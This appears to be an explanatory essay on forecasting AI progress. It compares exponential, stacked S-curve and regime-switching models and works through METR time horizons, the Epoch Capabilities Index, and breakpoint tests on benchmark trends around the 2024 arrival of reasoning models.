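# Regime-Switching and Stacked S-Curve Models of AI Progress

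## Exponential trends, S-curves and the drivers of AI progress

Stacked S-curve models and regime-switching models are two ways of forecasting a quantity whose growth has several successive causes. A stacked S-curve model adds up several curves, each of which rises and then levels off. A regime-switching model divides time into periods with different growth rates and assigns probabilities to the switches between them. Both appeal to forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) because the field's history is usually told as a series of methods that sped up progress for some years and then contributed less. Any such model has to forecast better than the simpler alternative, a single exponential, in which capability multiplies by the same factor each year, whatever the cause.

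### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. With a starting value A and a growth rate k,

y(t) = A · exp(kt),

and the quantity doubles every 0.69/k years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln y = ln A + kt, a straight line with slope k. Forecasters therefore plot such data on a log scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value instead of adding to it. A change of pace shows up as a bend, and a ruler is enough to extend the trend.

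Growth in the real world sooner or later meets a limit. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, traces the standard curve for this case, the logistic curve or S-curve, to the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who devised it in 1838 to describe populations. Its formula is

y(t) = C / (1 + exp(−(t − m)/w)).

C is the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. The midpoint m is the date when the curve reaches half its ceiling. This is also the inflection point, where growth per year peaks and then starts to fall. The width w sets how long the rise takes, with the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling lasting about 4.4 times w.

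Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the S-curve's shape through the equation that generates it. In the notation used here, growth per year equals (1/w) · (1 − y/C) · y. While y is tiny compared with C, the term in brackets is close to 1, so y grows almost exponentially at rate 1/w. As y approaches C, that term shrinks towards zero, and so does growth per year.

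The table compares an exponential with a growth rate of 1 per year with two logistic curves, each with a width of one year. The first logistic has a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint at year 6, and the second has a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint at year 8.3.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.248 | 0.247 | 0.248 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.83 |
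| 4 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 13.4 |
| 6 | 100 | 50 | 90.9 |
| 8 | 739 | 88.1 | 425 |
| 10 | 5,460 | 98.2 | 845 |

At year 2 the lower logistic curve is 1.8% below the exponential, a gap that a measurement error of a few per cent would hide. By year 10 the two logistic curves differ by a factor of almost nine. A logistic curve always falls short of its matching exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so a technology at 2% of its ceiling is 2% below the exponential.

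Early observations therefore pin down the growth rate but contain almost no information about the ceiling or the inflection point. Sandberg and colleagues give a more extreme example, a curve that stays purely exponential up to half its ceiling and only then starts to slow. Versions of this curve with different ceilings coincide exactly below the halfway mark, so even unlimited error-free data from that stretch could not distinguish them. Fitting a logistic curve to early data does produce an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate comes largely from the assumption that growth is logistic.

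The estimates also tend to be too low. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. Wagenvoort found that the downward bias can persist even when the data cover 30% of the curve. Oil is the classic case. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters repeatedly predicted an imminent peak while output kept rising.

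Across 120 historical cases of technology adoption, Wagenvoort found that growth curves were consistently asymmetric, unlike the logistic curve. In the best-fitting shape, growth is fastest at about 46% of the ceiling, and the approach to the top is slower than in a logistic curve. The difference is small for a rough picture of one technology, but it matters more when estimating the ceiling from only half a curve.

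### Drivers and regimes

A driver is a source of improvement that accounts for much of AI progress over some period. In the usual account, the first driver of the recent era was larger pretraining runs. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it, and from about 2019 developers used ever more data and computing power for this stage. The next driver was reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, and the models learn to work through a problem at length before replying. In 2026 many accounts also include AI itself as a driver, since models now do a growing share of the coding and experimentation needed to develop their successors.

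One reason a driver may fade is that each further improvement costs more to develop. In *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, the economist Robert Ayres (1987) gives some of the few hard figures on this, from the history of oil refining. The first process for cracking heavy oil into petrol, in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop. The improved processes of 1922, 1936 and 1942 cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and each raised performance by between 22% and 35% over the one before. After 1942 performance stopped improving. Pretraining is similar at least in its costs, since each further step up in capability has required a several-fold larger run.

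People can divide AI progress into different sets of drivers. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on forecasts of AI plateaus, refers to a single "scaling era" from 2019 to the present, during which researchers keep inventing new ways to generate data when the existing supply runs short. Someone who counts that way sees one driver and no handoff, meaning no period in which one driver fades and another takes over. A finer list might separate better algorithms, synthetic training data and the extra computation a model spends on each answer. Any model of successive drivers takes its history from such a list, so two careful people can model the same decade with different numbers of handoffs.

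A regime is a stretch of time in which progress follows one stable rule, for example a constant slope on the log scale. It is a pattern in a measurement, such as METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) or the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single score pooled from many benchmarks), whereas a driver is a cause of progress. A change of driver need not coincide with a change of regime. A new driver may take over just as the old one fades and leave the slope where it was, and a single driver can produce two regimes if its funding suddenly doubles.

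### The envelope of many S-curves

Forecasters were asking what a succession of S-curves adds up to long before anyone asked it about AI. Ayres set out a method called envelope-curve forecasting in a 1968 book chapter and a 1969 book. Hetman describes the procedure in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace advisory group. The forecaster chooses one function, such as moving people quickly, and plots against time the S-curve of every technology that has performed it. The forecaster then draws the envelope, a smooth line that touches each curve in turn.

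An envelope curve is attractive because the forecaster need not know what comes next. A forecast for propeller aircraft levels off as propellers reach their limits, but an envelope allows for engines that nobody has invented yet. Hetman states that the method assumes the newest system takes over before the old one has exhausted its potential. Many published envelopes were straight lines on a log scale, but Hetman expected an envelope to become an S-curve itself in the long run. Hetman also complained that the literature had been reusing the same examples for a decade.

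The early argument for extrapolating trends was inertia. In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) restates it for economic growth: an economy has so much momentum that its future is more likely to continue past trends than to break them. By then Ayres no longer trusted this conclusion, partly because the largest gains in the efficiency of turning fuel into useful work had come before 1970.

In the 1980s Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, presented the S-curve to company managers. He plotted a technology's performance against the effort spent on improving it, rather than against time. His curve flattens because each unit of effort yields less improvement, and a firm that keeps investing in a mature technology can lose to a rival that is just starting on the next technology's curve. The choice of axis matters for forecasting because a curve that flattens against effort can keep rising steadily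 against time for as long as spending grows fast enough.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil turned the envelope into a general law. He argued that a method gives exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then a change of method lets the growth continue. His main evidence is a plot of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century by speed per thousand dollars. It runs through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, which makes Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil's envelope is steeper than an exponential. Before 1950 the doubling time was three years, and it fell to two years in the 1950s and early 1960s and then to one. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, summarise the later version of the theory as "a cascade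 of S-curves", each steeper than the last, and note that critics have accused Kurzweil of arguing religiously.

Hetman's envelope eventually levels off, while Kurzweil's speeds up. The record of computing to 2001 is not enough to determine which is right in general, because it is a single chain that Kurzweil chose after it had already continued through four changes of method. Chains that broke are at least as informative as those that continued.

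### The airspeed record

Aircraft speed was a favourite subject of the envelope forecasters. One chart in Hetman projects the speed of American combat aircraft along two curves, an exponential and an S-curve with its ceiling at orbital velocity, 17,400 miles per hour. The report came out in May 1977. On 28 July 1976, a Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird had flown at 2,193 miles per hour (about 3,530 km/h), a record for jet aircraft that still stands. Woolen interviewed the crew for the US Air Force in *Mission Possible*.

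Up to that point, engines had succeeded one another as the theory predicted. Astral Codex Ten counts three or four generations, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets, and engineers improved each to its limit before moving on to the next. Ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and there was neither an economic case nor the regulatory will for a successor. Ayres had described part of the economic problem in 1987. Turbulence increases sharply near the speed of sound, and the power an aircraft needs rises disproportionately with its speed. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, burned several times as much fuel per passenger-kilometre as slower airliners and lost money despite premium fares and heavy subsidy.

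The forecasters who put the ceiling at orbital velocity were right about the physics, but the chain of S-curves stopped at about an eighth of that speed because nobody wanted to pay for the next one. Fitting a curve to the speeds alone would have given little warning that progress would stop there.

Even the point where the chain stops depends on which vehicles count. *Aircraft Speed Records*, which is arranged by class of vehicle, lists the X-15 rocket plane at 4,520 miles per hour in October 1967. That was twice the Blackbird's speed, almost nine years before the Blackbird's record. If any crewed vehicle counts, the chain extends to the Apollo 10 capsule, which re-entered the atmosphere at about 24,790 miles per hour in 1969.

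### The chance of another driver

An envelope forecast for AI therefore needs an estimate of whether and when another driver will arrive. The usual tool is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard of a new driver is constant at 0.3 per year, the chance that none has arrived after t years is exp(−0.3t). A new driver is then 26% likely to arrive within one year and 59% likely within three, and the average wait is 3.3 years.

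A hazard can also change with time. For processes that nobody understands, an Astral Codex Ten essay recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a thing will last about as long again as it already has. The essay applies the rule to the end of the AI trend, rather than to the arrival of a driver. If the trend is seven years old, its chance of surviving another s years is 7/(7 + s), so it has a 22% chance of ending within two years. The hazard starts at one in seven per year and falls as the trend ages. These figures depend only on the assumption of ignorance and the choice of start date. A forecaster who dates the trend from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, gets a 12 or 13% chance of it ending within two years.

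At the end of 2026, we can date the arrival of reasoning models to within a few months and debate how much the slope changed. We have no comparable evidence about the next driver. People in the field may well guess what it will be. Ayres argued that experts foresee most breakthroughs, and noted that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their papers for the telephone on the same day. Predicting when the next driver will arrive is harder. In 1987, Ayres remarked that nobody was still predicting when a computer would beat the best human chess players, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion ten years later. Today's measurements could look the same whether the next driver arrives in six months or in ten years, so a forecast has to cover both.

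## Choosing a measure of progress

Most measurements of AI progress start as scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so as models improve, the best score on any benchmark traces something like an S-curve. At first every model fails almost everything, then scores climb, and they level off when few questions remain to get right. The curve has this shape whether growth in the models' underlying ability is speeding up or slowing down.

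Researchers call the flat top saturation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release. OpenAI's o1 and o3, for example, would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading. The flat bottom is just as uninformative. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much more capable.

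The ceiling was hard to estimate for oil and aircraft. A benchmark has a known ceiling, but that ceiling is a property of the test. Mistakes in the answer key may lower it to 95%, and random guessing on four-option questions raises the floor to 25%. So a curve that flattens at 95% is not evidence that the models have stopped improving.

### Joining benchmarks into one index

A longer record needs several benchmarks of different difficulty, joined end to end. The research group Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the method of Ho and colleagues. The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of test questions from the same set of answers. Each model gets one number for ability. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and the predicted score is

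score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Turning the formula round gives

ln(score/(1 − score)) = slope × (ability − difficulty).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the method's measure of progress is not capped by the maximum score on any single test.

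Suppose one new model comes out each year, and each model's ability is two units higher than the last. Benchmark A is easy, with difficulty 0 and slope 1, and Benchmark B is hard, with difficulty 5 and slope 1.5.

| Year | Ability | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2 | 88.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 98.2% | 18.2% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.8% | 81.8% |
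| 6 | 8 | 100.0% | 98.9% |

Someone watching only A would see a gain of 38 points in year 3, 10 in year 4 and less than 2 in year 5, and might conclude that progress had collapsed. B alone would show no gain for three years and then a sudden, large one.

A forecaster who does not know the abilities can recover the straight line from scores on A for years 1 to 4 and on B for years 3 to 6. The forecaster first sets A's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, so the log-odds of a score on A equal the model's ability. This gives abilities of 2 for the year-3 model and 4 for the year-4 model. Both models also took B, where their log-odds are −4.5 and −1.5. Between the two models, ability rises by 2 and log-odds on B rise by 3, so B's slope is 1.5. For the year-4 model, −1.5 = 1.5 × (4 − difficulty), so B's difficulty is 5. The last two models took only B, where their log-odds of 1.5 and 4.5 convert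 to abilities of 6 and 8, which continue the straight line.

The join depends entirely on the two models that took both tests. Without them, the later models could be placed anywhere above or below the earlier ones. The join is also sensitive to small errors when a score on either test is close to the ceiling. If the year-4 model had scored 97.2% on A instead of 98.2%, the same steps would give it an ability of 3.55 and give B a slope of 1.94. Every later gain would then shrink from 2 units a year to 1.55. An error of one percentage point would therefore create a false slowdown of almost a quarter, starting exactly where B replaces A.

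Real data spread this risk over many joins. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings, and left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The fitting procedure adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. The difficulty of the hardest benchmarks is still poorly estimated, because few models do well on them and so most of their scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think the method somewhat overestimates it.

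The benchmark scores alone cannot determine the scale. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published ECI stretches and shifts these values so that GPT-5 scores 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model with twice the ECI score is not twice as capable.

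The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the original scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The rise is nearly linear, and the formula doesn't force this, since the fit uses no release dates.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled human needs to do it, which is easy to picture. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. Each AI model then attempts every task several times.

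For each model, METR fits

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)),

where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are specific to the model. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. This is nearly the formula behind the ECI, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that human times set the difficulties in advance. The horizon at 80% reliability is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with h of 12 hours and β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of only about 71 minutes.

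A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI model can keep working. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance of succeeding at every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

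The choice of tasks in the suite affects the trend. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, even though the AI models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

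The revision also raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed humans on only five of the 31. By February, METR (2026) was calling the new suite "nearly saturated". In March, after correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure, it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

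METR's (2026) analysis of the modelling choices shows why estimates at the top of the scale are so uncertain. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so little data constrained the right-hand side of the curve. When METR pretended that Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical model was strictly better. This happened because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Dropping the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to just over 7 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of them.

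Errors in the human times also inflate horizon estimates. METR found that 80% of individual human attempts fell within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates fell within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times therefore probably include many whose length METR overestimated. One rough correction for this lowers the Opus 4.6 horizon by 25 to 40%.

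The slope of the trend is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line on a log scale up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, which could happen if METR's strongest contractors took the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

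METR revised its tasks again in November 2026, in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite includes far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

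METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on these. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks extend the range of the old measure, but success on open-ended tasks is a different quantity, so forecasters should plot it separately.

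### One history, three shapes

The ECI and the time horizon track each other closely. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion on about 60% of the models that had both measurements and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes,

time horizon = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58).

A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, so it doubles every 4.1 months (the paper's text rounds this to about 5). The next table follows an imaginary frontier that starts at GPT-4's level and improves at this rate. The benchmark in the third column has a difficulty of 2.15 and a slope of 4.

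| Year | Ability | Benchmark score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 10% | 3.8 minutes |
| 1 | 2.15 | 50% | 29 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 90% | 3.6 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 98.8% | 28 hours |

The same progress is a straight line when plotted as ability, an S-curve when plotted as a benchmark score, and an exponential when plotted as a time horizon. Whether AI progress is exponential or an S-curve therefore depends on the unit. A single exponential in time horizon and a straight line in the ECI are the same forecast, so testing one against the other doesn't compare different forecasts.

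Even the date of an inflection point depends on the unit. Suppose that ability follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 4. Its growth per year peaks when ability reaches 2. If ability is converted to time horizons, growth in hours per year does not peak until ability reaches about 3.75, which is 2.7 widths of the curve later. Between those two points, progress is slowing when measured in ability but still speeding up when measured in hours.

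Some features of a progress curve stay the same when the unit changes. Models keep their ranking, and a complete halt is flat on any scale that has not saturated. A sudden bend at a particular date also remains after any smooth conversion, which matters when forecasters look for breakpoints. But a suitable choice of unit can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line.

Conversions need not be smooth, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR's estimates put GPT-4o, from May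 2024, at about 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at about an hour. The best models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between those dates, just as reasoning models were arriving, so some of the apparent speed-up in that period may come from the uneven relationship between time horizon and difficulty.

### Objections to the scale

Unlike temperature, AI ability has no natural unit. The ECI treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 73%, because the logistic formula spaces them equally. Another S-shaped formula might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Hours are a real unit, but they are no better as a direct measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve, so if hours measured ability directly, that one update would be a bigger advance than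 all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5.

I take this objection to be fatal to statements such as "AI is getting exponentially smarter".

This problem matters much less for a forecast stated in a specific unit, for example that METR's 50% horizon will pass 200 hours by a certain date. Such a forecast needs a measure that stays the same over time and correlates with other things people care about. The index does fairly well on the second requirement. It predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks, which typically explained about 62% of the variation.

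AI ability also consists of more than one skill. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified but fell short on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. A single number still works tolerably on average, explaining 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, but it becomes a worse summary when a new driver of progress improves only some skills. Epoch AI notes that the measures on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. An index with more coding benchmarks would show a larger effect from reasoning models than one with more tests of judgement.

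The timing of new benchmarks is also not random, because people write them to separate the models of the day and drop them once every model scores 95%. Many benchmarks introduced from 2024 onwards tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models were built to do. The index's joint fit estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope, so a harder or more sensitive test does not by itself raise any model's estimated ability, as long as every benchmark follows the same S-shaped formula and measures the same mix of skills. If the mix shifts towards what the newest models do best, the fit will count the shift as progress.

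METR avoids thin overlap because each model attempts essentially the whole suite, but the suite still combines different sources, with the shortest tasks coming from one collection and most of the longer ones from another. Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability because they involve many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes it 61% of the time. Steady improvement could therefore look faster once models reach the long tasks. The ECI and the time horizon both show faster progress from about 2024, but both also moved on to more demanding tests of reasoning around then, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent measurements would give.

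### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most jobs are messier. The writer Naam (2026) tried to measure this difference in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published that November. Naam compared benchmark horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, all at 80% reliability. For the same models, horizons converted from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those in real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The best model available on 1 September had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google. Those ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

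The OpenAI figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an 18 November post about coding agents in its research. It can be checked against another of the company's numbers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. If both figures describe the same agents, a logistic curve through them has a slope of about 0.6 and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR's results for Opus 4.6 imply almost the same slope, so 12 minutes is believable. It is also compatible with a September post in which OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can complete some tasks of that length and still fail more than a fifth of those that take half an hour. None of this tests the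 Google figure, for which Naam cites the model card of Gemini 4 Argon.

The benchmark side of the larger ratio looks less secure. The 26.7 hours was converted from ECI scores, not measured by METR. If GPT-6 Astra's working week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, a slope of 0.6 would put its 80% horizon near 4 hours. That is 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, still a large gap, but much closer to Naam's ratio of 33 than to 133.

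Part of the gap comes from how METR measures human completion times. Its contractors start without any background on a task, and METR says their times probably exceed what an expert would need in an ordinary job. If an employee who knows the code is five times as fast, a ten-hour benchmark task corresponds to two hours of real work, which accounts for a factor of five in the gap.

The choice of 80% also matters because some workplace requests fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing information or an impossible goal. A model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about an hour. If 15% of requests fail regardless of length, its 50% horizon falls to 5.5 hours and its 80% horizon to 6 minutes. The kind of work can also matter as much as its length. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail on 75% of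 complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

A constant gap only shifts the forecast later. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 22 months at METR's pace of one doubling every 131 days. A widening gap is more serious, because progress in real work would then be slower than the benchmark trend. Naam argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolations implied. But four months is a short record, and OpenAI said in September that its researchers were using agents for increasingly complex tasks, which would hold the measured horizon down even as the agents improved.

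## Deciding whether the rate of progress has changed

New models scatter around any trend line, so two or three strong releases in a row can look like a change of pace. Forecasters usually use segmented regression to distinguish a new regime from chance. They fit one straight line to the whole record, then two lines joined at a breakpoint, and check whether the second fit improves on the first by more than its extra flexibility alone would explain.

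### One line or two

The two-line model is

score = a + b · t + d · max(0, t − τ),

where t is time and τ (tau) is the breakpoint. Before τ the last term is zero and the slope is b. After τ the slope is b + d. For any given τ, least squares finds the a, b and d that minimize the sum of squared gaps between the data and the lines, known as the RSS. A computer repeats this for many values of τ and keeps the one with the lowest RSS.

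Two lines never fit worse than one, because setting d to zero gives the single line back. The comparison therefore needs a penalty for complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln(n).

Here n is the number of data points and k is the number of parameters, the values estimated from the data. The first term falls as the fit improves, the second rises with each added parameter, and the model with the lower total is the better choice. A single line has two parameters. Two joined lines have four, because the second slope and the date where the lines join are also estimated.

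Epoch AI ran this test on ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the 17 of 149 models that beat every earlier one, and tried 5,000 breakpoints in the middle 80% of the dates. The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, making it 1.85 times as steep. Epoch AI published the first two BIC values below. The values in the other two rows come from applying the same formula to the same 17 scores.

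| Model | Parameters | RSS | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 236.8 | 50.4 |
| Two lines, date found by search (8 April 2024) | 4 | 138.2 | 47.0 |
| Two lines, date fixed at 12 September 2024 | 3 | 158.8 | 46.5 |
| Smooth quadratic curve | 3 | 179.6 | 48.6 |

Adding the bend cuts the squared error by 42%, which lowers the first term of the BIC by 9.1. The two extra parameters each add a penalty of 2.83, so the two-line model's BIC is 3.4 lower overall. For someone who began with no preference between the models, this gives odds of about 5.7 to 1 in favour of a break. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence, and the single line already explains 94% of the variation.

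### The price of searching for a date

A date chosen by search needs a stricter test than one fixed in advance, because every date tried is another chance for noise to look like a bend. Five independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Epoch AI's search over 5,000 dates amounts to more than one independent test but far fewer than 5,000, because moving the break by a day barely changes a fit to 17 points.

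The usual test statistic is the drop in squared error (about 99) divided by the remaining squared error per degree of freedom (138.2/14), which gives 10.0. If 8 April 2024 had been chosen as the break date in advance, noise alone would push this statistic above 4.6 only one time in twenty. Searching for the best date raises that threshold. In the textbook large-sample problem, where one coefficient may change at any date in the middle 70% of the record, it rises from 3.8 to almost 9. That figure doesn't apply exactly to 17 points and two lines that have to meet, but Epoch AI's break would probably still exceed the correct threshold, though by a much smaller margin.

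The BIC penalizes the date of the change lightly, because it counts the date as one parameter like any other. Counting it as two would cut the two-line model's lead from 3.4 to 0.6, and counting it as three would put the single line ahead by 2.2.

Epoch AI also resampled the 17 points 2,000 times with replacement, and two lines had the lower BIC in about 80% of the resamples. This checks whether the result depends on a few particular models, but it does not give the false-alarm rate. To estimate that rate, a forecaster would simulate many histories with no break, run the same search on each, and count how often an equally good bend appeared.

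Both tests also assume that each model's error is independent of the others. Successive record-holders often come from the same developer and share training methods, and the index estimates all their scores jointly. The seventeen points therefore probably share some error, which means they carry less information than independent points would.

### The 2024 break

A later Epoch AI analysis, using data from September 2026, split the record by type of model instead of by date. It fitted one line to the successive best reasoning models and another to the best models without reasoning. Readers can check the slopes by hand using the first and last models on each line. Among models without reasoning, GPT-4 scored 126.19 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.63 in February 2025. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first two, scored 136.64 in September 2024, and Anthropic's Claude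 Fable 5 scored 162.48 in June 2026.

Without reasoning: (137.63 − 126.19) / 1.96 years = 5.8 points a year

With reasoning: (162.48 − 136.64) / 1.74 years = 14.9 points a year

Epoch AI's own figures are 6 and 14. Its second slope is lower than the hand calculation because o1-mini was slightly below the fitted line and Fable 5 slightly above it.

The earlier analysis estimated a rate of 8 points a year before the break, rather than 6, mainly because its data went back to 2021. The best score rose from 104 to 119 between December 2021 and March 2022, though these early estimates are rough (the interval for DeepMind's Gopher runs from 82 to 110). After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the best score rose by less than 1.5 points in 13 months. So the slower "regime" is an average of a steep climb and a year of almost no increase. Three models from this period, Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, account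 for three quarters of the squared error remaining in the two-line fit.

Models without reasoning have not improved steadily either. In the later data, their best score rose by 0.3 points in the almost one year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11.1 points in the following year, up to GPT-4.5. The second rate is much closer to that of reasoning models than to 6 points a year. Something seems to have sped up progress in both kinds of model in 2024, unless the index overrates the first GPT-4. It may well do so, because the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored four points lower.

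The estimated break is too early to match the release of reasoning models. OpenAI released its first on 12 September 2024, five months after the best-fitting date in April. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break, March 2023 to 19 August 2024, also ends before that release. Ho and colleagues also put the break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 on their original scale, a factor of 1.95.

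The estimated break in spring 2024 could mean that another cause sped up progress before reasoning models did, or it could be a product of the method. This kind of segmented regression requires the two lines to meet at the break, but Epoch AI later fitted separate lines that do not meet where the reasoning line begins. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, a gap equal to almost nine months of progress at the older pace. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A fit that cannot include a jump has to start rising faster before the jump happens, so it shows a September jump as a change in slope in the spring.

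The third row of the table tests this idea by fixing the break at 12 September. This gives a slightly lower BIC than the April date found by search, because a date fixed on outside grounds does not count as a fitted parameter. Strictly, nobody fixed the September date in advance, since it was chosen knowing what happened. But BIC alone cannot distinguish April from September, and I would not use the April date as evidence against reasoning models as the cause.

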